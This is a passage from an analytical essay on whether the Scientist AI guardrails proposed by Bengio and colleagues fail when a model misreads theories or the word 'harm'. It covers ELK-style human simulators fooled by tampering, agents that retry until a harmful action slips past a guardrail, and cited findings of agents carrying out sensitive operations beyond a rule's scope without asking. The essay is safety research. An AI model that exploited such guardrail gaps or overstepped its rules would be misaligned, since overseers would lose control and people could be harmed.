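| Entailment and contradiction | "It rained" should not be more probable than "There was precipitation" | counting snow as rain, which makes the two equal |
| Factual statement against communication act | "The river is high" should differ from "The mayor said the river is high" if the mayor is unreliable | taking "high" to mean what an expert would call high |
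| Unfamiliar domains | "The minister meant to mislead voters", where training data contain mostly claims about such things | any misreading, if the testers don't know the right answer |

A different entailment test would catch the snow error. A Predictor that counts snow as rain must treat "It snowed but did not rain" as a contradiction, so asking about that sentence would reveal the error. The tests are useful, but they depend on someone thinking of the right pair of sentences.

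To test the related assumption that facts, and not just people's statements, make up much of the explanations, Bengio and colleagues suggest inspecting the Explainer's proposals. They also suggest checking that answers about a claim are consistent with answers about who made it. They leave all this testing to future work. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as something researchers were building, and the developers do not appear to have published any results from these tests by early December.

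### Does the fault return one level up?

An average over readings still needs something to list the readings and weight them. If a model does both, the formula becomes

q(x | t) = sum over z of q(z | t) · q(x | z)

The model may give the possible readings of a theory the wrong weights or leave out the intended one. Each reading is also a piece of text that the model has to interpret, so the model may misapply it.

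Wrong weights do limited harm, because if the intended reading has a weight of w, the text's likelihood is never less than w times what it would have been with that reading alone. Suppose the author meant 30% of days, but the model gives that reading a weight of 1% and the 50% reading 99%. The data favor the rival by about 7 to 1 after one January, but they favor the text by about 12 to 1 after ten Januaries.

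There is no such limit if the intended reading is missing from the model's list. Suppose the author meant a 40% chance of rain, it does rain on 40% of days, and the model lists only 30% and 50%. The posterior slowly settles on 50%, which has the slightly smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, and the forecast stays ten percentage points too high. This is the same problem as the 60% coin, with readings in place of coins.

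One could add a catch-all reading under which every rate of rain is equally plausible. The forecast would then approach 40% as data came in. But the catch-all also lets "often" mean 5% of days, so the text would again be very hard to refute. It also covers only the readings its designer had in mind. For example, if every listed reading counts snow as rain, allowing every possible rate doesn't correct that.

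The third fault, misapplying a reading, could lead to an endless regress. "Rain on 30% of days" doesn't specify how much drizzle makes a rainy day, so it needs readings of its own, and those may need more. This is harmless if each round of clarification settles most of what the previous one left open. Suppose the readings of a sentence imply probabilities up to 20 percentage points apart, and each round removes nine tenths of the gap. After two rounds the gap is 0.2 points, which is too small to matter for most purposes. "At least 0.2 mm of liquid water in the airport gauge on 30% of days" probably leaves a gap of about that size.

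Definitions may never settle the meaning of other words. Someone could define "harm" as a serious setback to a person's interests, but "serious" and "interests" are no clearer than "harm". Further definitions could make the text longer without bringing its readings closer together.

The gap can also shrink towards the wrong answer. A model that counts snow as rain might offer thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 1 mm, all of which count melted snow. Asking the same model for more precise readings would make its probabilities more exact without correcting this error. The regress is vicious when the model repeats its omission at every level, as it does here, and fairly harmless when the omissions are small and differ from one level to the next.

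Stopping it requires evidence from outside the model. The author of a theory could say whether a day with snow but no rain counts as rainy, and that answer would expose the error. Records from an instrument that distinguishes snow from rain could also expose it. A dictionary or a separately trained model might supply the missing reading, although models trained on similar text may omit it too. The system receives all this evidence as text, which it could again misread, but a "no" about one snowy day leaves far less to interpret than a definition of rain.

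### A reading that tracks what people would say

People can correct a misreading only when they know the right answer. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge concerns cases where they don't. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One component, the *predictor*, forecasts what a camera will show. Another, the *reporter*, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?". People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer.

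Two different reporters could pass this training perfectly. A *direct translator* reports where the diamond is according to the predictor's model of the world. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the video. They disagree only when the video would fool people, for instance because a thief has left a convincing fake.

The sentence "The diamond is in the room" has two readings, that the diamond is there and that a person watching would believe it is. The sentence is not vague. Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider only questions with clear answers, so the difficulty would remain even if philosophers solved the problem of vagueness.

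Both readings fit every training case equally well, so training doesn't change their odds. For the fake diamond, the first reading gives a probability near 0 and the second gives one near 1. If each reading has a weight of 50%, averaging them gives about 0.5, which is a useful warning. But if the prior favours the second reading by a million to one, the average is close to 1 and there is no warning.

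Christiano and colleagues argue that a preference for short descriptions could favour the wrong reading, the human simulator, even though the direct translator doesn't have to imitate a whole person. The length of the human simulator depends on how complicated human thinking is, which doesn't change as AI improves. The direct translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's, and that becomes harder as the predictor's model grows or uses less familiar concepts. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, for example, finding "diamond" and "room" in its calculations could take a very long description.

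Human labelling errors make the problem worse. Suppose people mislabel ten training cases, and the likelihood assumes a 1% error rate. The human simulator predicts those mistakes and the direct translator doesn't, so the data favour the simulator by 99¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, to one.

Contextualization should help with this, because Scientist AI would record only that a guard said the diamond was there, and what the guard could see would explain the mistake. Bengio and colleagues also argue that facts usually explain such records better than opinions do. Events generally cause people's beliefs about them, and one fact can explain what many people say in different settings. If a jeweller later examines the stone and finds that it is glass, a theft would explain the jeweller's report, but the guard's opinion would not.

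However, a subtler reading fits both records: "The diamond is in the room" means that the best-informed people would eventually conclude that it is. Christiano and colleagues meet the same difficulty when they try to improve the training data. They consider having the person who tampered with the camera label the cases, and then consider having AI assistants help people understand what happened. Each time, they describe a better-informed human simulator that also fits the new data. This simulator gives wrong answers only when people could not work out the deception even with the available help.

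Consistency tests might not separate the readings either. Such a test could show the reporter pairs of nearly identical scenes, with obvious tampering in only one of each pair, and penalise inconsistent answers. Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could learn to pass every consistency check that people can apply. They suspect that such a strategy always exists, but they consider their argument far from conclusive, because answering honestly might take less computation. They reject a proposal if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely. Their argument therefore shows only that fitting the data and passing consistency tests would not rule out the wrong reading, not that Scientist AI would learn it.

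Scientist AI has a safeguard that the vault lacks. Its Explainer must put its latent variables into words, and training penalises explanations that don't support the prediction. Bengio and colleagues accept that this is only a partial solution, because the network could hold beliefs that never appear as statements. In the FAR.AI talk, Bengio argued that a partial solution is enough for safety, because people could trust whatever the system stated with high confidence, even if it failed to report something it had worked out.

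That argument requires the Predictor to interpret the statement as people intend. If it took "The diamond is in the room" to mean that any investigator would conclude that the diamond is there, it could give the statement a probability of 99% after a theft no investigator could detect. That probability would be well calibrated for the Predictor's interpretation, even though the diamond was gone.

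## When would a misreading make a safety check fail?

A *guardrail* is a check that blocks an action or answer when its estimated risk of harm exceeds a threshold. A guardrail that relies on the Predictor's probabilities can fail to block a harmful action if those probabilities are well calibrated for the wrong meaning of a statement.

LawZero illustrates the check with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing this figure, the system uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a designated harm if the user gets the answer and if the user gets nothing. The probability if the user gets the answer is 30%, which is much too high for a toxin, so the system withholds it.

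In the version that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026, the system withholds an answer if

logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | answer withheld) ≥ α

where H is the harmful event, α is a threshold, and logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. If the chance of harm is 1% without the answer and 30% with it, the difference is about 3.7, which means that releasing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 42.

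Language enters the calculation in two places. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues give a formula that separates them:

P(harm | action, theory) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action, theory) · P(harm | outcome)

The theories about the world supply the first factor, and the description of harm supplies the second. An interpreter that misreads a theory may predict the wrong outcome, while one that misreads "harm" may predict the outcome correctly but fail to count it as harm. Later observations can reveal a wrong prediction, but they can't show that an outcome such as distress counts as harm unless the data include people's judgments about that.

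The 2026 paper leaves the choice of H to people, who can write it in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues concede that describing harm well enough to withstand an optimising AI would arguably solve the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, but argue that H doesn't have to be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. However, the guardrail is where a misreading of "harm" matters.

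### Three readings of "harm"

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed that a guardrail should consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule rather than commit to one. It would estimate the probability that an action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that probability is too high. It could then reject an action that is dangerous under only some interpretations, provided they are plausible enough. The paper also describes estimating the expected probability of harm, which is an average over interpretations and can give a very different result.

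Suppose an AI agent handles messages and bills for a clinic, under the rule "Do not harm patients". Its guardrail blocks any action with a risk of harm above 10%. This is simpler than the 2026 rule, which is based on the increase in risk. The table shows the weight the interpreter gives to each of three readings of "harm". All the numbers are invented.

| Action | Injury (weight 60%) | Injury or serious distress (30%) | Injury, serious distress or financial loss (10%) | Average risk | Worst risk |
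|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book an appointment | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Send a serious diagnosis by text message | 1% | 20% | 20% | 8.6% | 20% |
| Charge for a missed appointment | 0.1% | 1% | 90% | 9.4% | 90% |

Each reading here includes the narrower ones, so the chance of violating at least one reading equals the risk under the broadest reading. If the readings overlapped only partly, that chance could be higher than the risk under any single reading.

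The average rule allows all three actions, while the worst-case rule blocks the text messages and the charges. Suppose the clinic meant injury or serious distress. The average rule then allows messages with a 20% risk, twice the limit. The worst-case rule blocks them, but it also blocks charges with only a 1% risk. If the agent proposes 900 appointments, 10 messages and 90 charges, the worst-case rule blocks 100 actions, 90 of them false alarms. Blocking these 100 actions prevents about three cases of injury or serious distress, two from the messages and one from the charges.

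Ignoring any reading with a weight below 20% would remove all 90 false alarms, but the guardrail would then depend heavily on the interpreter's weights. If the clinic had meant to protect patients from financial loss as well, the guardrail would allow 90 charges that each have a 90% chance of doing harm. If the interpreter never lists the intended reading, that reading has no effect under either rule.

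A guardrail can also discard this information. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a model that internally compares the strongest safe and unsafe interpretations of a prompt, then outputs only the winner. Someone who sees only the label "safe" can't tell whether the unsafe interpretation was absurd or nearly won.

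### A floor under the true theory

A guardrail can apply the same caution to theories. The 2024 rule, which multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, is guaranteed only for independent observations. Bengio and colleagues also prove a result for observations that depend on each other, as happens when an agent's earlier actions affect what it sees later.

For any small number δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, with probability at least 1 − δ, however much data arrives. If the prior is 0.5 and δ is 0.01, the posterior stays at or above 0.005 in at least 99% of cases.

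The guardrail ranks the theories by their posteriors and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. (This α is different from the threshold in the 2026 rule.) If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. While the true theory is in the set, the highest risk under any theory in the set is an upper limit on the real risk.

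The theorem assumes that the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that one of them is true and has a prior above zero, and that the posterior uses each theory's own probabilities for the data. The theories don't have to be distinct. Nobody knows the true theory's prior, so nobody can be sure that α is small enough. If the prior halves for every extra bit, a true theory 300 bits long would require an α below about 5 × 10⁻⁹³ when δ is 0.01. The set would then probably include many far-fetched theories, some of which would treat harmless actions as dangerous.

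Bengio and colleagues tested the trade-off in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options to earn rewards, but a reward above a certain limit causes an explosion that ends the game. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

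### How a misreading breaks through the floor

The floor exists because rival theories cannot gain on the true theory on average. Each observation x multiplies a rival's odds against the true theory by R(x) / P*(x), where R(x) is the rival's probability for x and P*(x) is the true theory's. Since x occurs with probability P*(x), the average multiplier is

sum over x of P*(x) · [R(x) / P*(x)] = sum over x of R(x) ≤ 1

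where x runs over the observations that can occur. A rival can still get ahead by luck, but a large lead is unlikely.

P* appears twice in the first sum, once as the frequency with which the world produces x and once as the true theory's own likelihood. The two cancel only if they are the same. If t is the true theory text and s is a rival text, the interpreter's average multiplier is

sum over x of P*(x) · [q(x | s) / q(x | t)]

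This can exceed 1, and the proof no longer limits the rival's lead.

Suppose that, according to the true theory, a diagnosis sent by text message seriously distresses one patient in five, and that according to a rival theory the figure is 8%. The interpreter reads the rival correctly but treats "one in five" as an exaggeration and assigns a probability of 5%. The rival's average multiplier is then 0.2 × (0.08 / 0.05) + 0.8 × (0.92 / 0.95), or about 1.09. If 20 out of 100 messages cause serious distress and the priors are equal, the posterior odds favor the rival by about 930 to 1. If the interpreter had read both theories correctly, the odds would have favored the true theory by about 1,270 to 1.

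The true text's posterior is now about 0.001, below the supposed floor of 0.005. With α at 0.004, the guardrail drops the true text and keeps only the rival. The rival's risk of 8% is under the clinic's limit of 10%, so the guardrail allows messages with a real risk of 20%. Keeping the true text would not have helped, because the interpreter would still have derived a risk of 5% from it. The misreading of receipts that produced odds of 130,000 to one against a true theory would also push that theory's posterior below the floor.

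The theorem remains correct, but it assumes that one of the theories is true, and this assumption fails because the interpreter doesn't assign the true distribution to any text. If the interpreter happened to assign some other text the right probabilities for both the data and the harm, the guarantee would apply to that text.

A theory can match the data and still be wrong about what H means. Bengio and colleagues describe two theories that agree on everything observed so far. In one, H means that harm has occurred, and in the other, that someone has recorded harm. The data cannot distinguish between them while the records are accurate, and favour the wrong one if the recording fails. Their remedy is to make α small enough that both theories are likely to stay in the set until the first failure. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can then block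 the first attempt to tamper. This caution is useful because nobody has to settle which reading is right, but it requires an interpreter that has both readings available and applies them correctly.

### Mistakes without an aim

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead ask how likely training is to produce a Predictor whose errors combine to let a serious harm happen. In Appendix C.4, they apply this question to errors about meaning and argue that isolated ones are tolerable, just as isolated prediction errors are. Errors are dangerous only if they combine to keep a harmful plan going, for instance by making the guardrail underestimate the risk at every step. Such patterns should be rare among possible Predictors. Training should not favour them, because it never rewards a Predictor for what happens after the system releases its predictions.

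Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit over the whole deployment, compared with never releasing a prediction. They group Predictors that have similar training losses and prove that, at every step of training,

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this, but they acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

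The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

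The bound covers only danger from hidden goals in the Predictor. It excludes deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor, and uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

The bound also doesn't show that the posterior gives the relevant dangers enough probability. Bengio and colleagues treat that as a separate question, and also have to assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk within the limit. Checking each answer separately doesn't ensure that the total stays within it. If 50 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the effects add up, together they multiply the odds by almost 150.

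### One misreading, many errors

A Predictor that does not count emotional dependence on a chatbot as harm may misjudge all 10,000 replies for that reason. If 1% of Predictors had this misreading, about 1% would make all 10,000 errors. If each error instead had an independent 1% chance, the fraction would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The errors all go in the same direction because they depend on how the Predictor reads the word "harm", even though it has no hidden goal.

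The 2026 paper allows for this possibility. Its argument for rarity depends on how many independent errors a harm requires, and here it requires only one. Bengio and colleagues add that the argument can fail if the harmful errors coincide with changes to the Predictor that hardly affect its training loss. In Appendix C.4 they accept that a systematic misreading aligned with H would be dangerous, and that it could arise by accident or from inadequate semantic coverage. But they argue that it would still have to be rare, and that training should not make it more common.

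But training could make a misreading more common without rewarding any consequences. If the training text mostly uses "harm" to mean physical injury, a Predictor that adopts this narrow meaning may fit the data well. Predictors from separate training runs could all learn it, which would make C large.

The definition of a dangerous Predictor has another gap, because it measures danger by the posterior's probability of H. If the posterior also takes "harm" to mean injury, a Predictor that matches it perfectly might not count as dangerous, even if it lets a chatbot cause severe distress. The bound could then hold even though the guardrail failed to do what people wanted.

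Some existing guardrails make such one-sided errors. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested guardrail models on instructions to robots that were harmful only because of their context. Human annotators recognised the harmful intent in 82% of these instructions, but the guardrails did so in at most 6%. The paper attributes this mainly to the guardrails having been developed for chat, where the goal of a harmful request is usually explicit.

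*SpecEval* (2025) reports a misreading by language models that judged whether other models followed OpenAI's written rules. Under one rule, a model should try to prevent imminent harm but avoid advice that could cause injury if wrong. The judges gave most models low scores because the models' answers leaned towards preventing the harm instead of giving strong disclaimers and generic advice. The judges had followed the rule's narrow wording rather than its purpose. Training on those scores would teach models to be less helpful in an emergency.

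Neither study tested a system trained like Scientist AI, so a Predictor might avoid these particular faults. But both studies' results make it unwise to assume by default that misreadings are independent.

### An agent that finds the gaps

Even rare errors can matter if an AI agent tries many actions. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000, and the agent proposes new versions of a harmful action until one passes. If the errors are independent, the agent has a 63% chance of success within 10,000 attempts and more than 99% within 50,000. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend harm, as long as it keeps trying after each refusal. Once it finds wording that the guardrail misreads, it can reuse that wording.

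The Predictor's training doesn't prevent this, because the Predictor stays the same while the agent searches. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed as an open problem how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. The 2025 proposal offers two partial defences. The guardrail should be at least as capable as the agent it checks, and it should reject requests whose premises are contradictory or extremely improbable, because its estimates are least reliable for those requests. Rejecting them would stop some strained scenarios, but not an ordinary request such as sending a diagnosis by text message.

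Agents can also bypass a rule without searching for a gap in it. *No Attack Required* (2026) examined *skills*, written instructions that tell AI agents how to do particular tasks. Agents followed each safety rule literally and carried out operations outside its stated scope without asking for confirmation, however sensitive the operations were. The rules that agents broke often contained undefined terms such as "sensitive" and "critical action". A language model that rated the rules for clarity often missed these defects, which became apparent only when agents ran the skills.

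That paper recommends rules that people can test in operation rather than leave to probabilistic interpretation, which is nearly the opposite of the 2025 proposal. Like formal specifications, such rules cover only dangers that someone can define in advance.

### What caution can achieve

Bengio and colleagues' main reply would be that the system can withhold answers when uncertain and use conservative thresholds. If the Predictor's estimate could be up to three percentage points away from the posterior, for example, the clinic could lower its limit from 10% to 7%. The average rule would then block the text messages, whose average risk is 8.6%. It would also block the charges, at 9.4%, and so produce the same 90 false alarms as the worst-case rule.

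This margin covers the gap between the Predictor and the posterior, but not a missing reading. If the interpreter's readings include only injury, its risk estimate is 1% for the messages and 0.1% for both the charges and the appointments. A limit of 0.5% would still block the messages, because serious distress sometimes leads to injury. But no limit could block the charges without also blocking the appointments. Lowering the limit therefore helps with an omitted harm only if that harm tends to occur alongside one that the readings include.

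Under the 2026 rule, reading "harm" as broadly as possible can hide a serious risk. Suppose an answer raises the chance of severe harm from 0.1% to 1%, which increases the log-odds by 2.3. If "harm" also includes mild distress, which half of users experience anyway, the total might rise only from 50% to 50.45%, which increases the log-odds by about 0.02. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail withholds the answer under the narrow reading but releases it under the broad one.

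Withholding an answer can also do harm, for example, when a chatbot stops replying to someone in a crisis. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious choice and accept that situations where it isn't need a separate analysis.

To rely on the 2026 argument, its supporters would need to show that a trained Predictor's misreadings of harm-related statements are largely unrelated, which they could test by comparing errors across many queries and several training runs. They would also need evidence that the intended reading of "harm" keeps enough weight to trigger the guardrail, even when an agent is searching for exceptions. False alarms would have to be rare enough that people don't turn the guardrail off.

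Isolated misreadings would not defeat the argument, so a critic would have to find a misreading that persists after training on contextualized data, fits those data about as well as the intended reading, and lowers the estimated risk in enough cases to permit a serious harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest a similar search, in which testers train many Predictors and look for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, though the claim could still be false if testers found none. The testers would also have to judge danger by what people mean by "harm", because a search that used the posterior's reading would miss any mistake the posterior shares with the Predictors.
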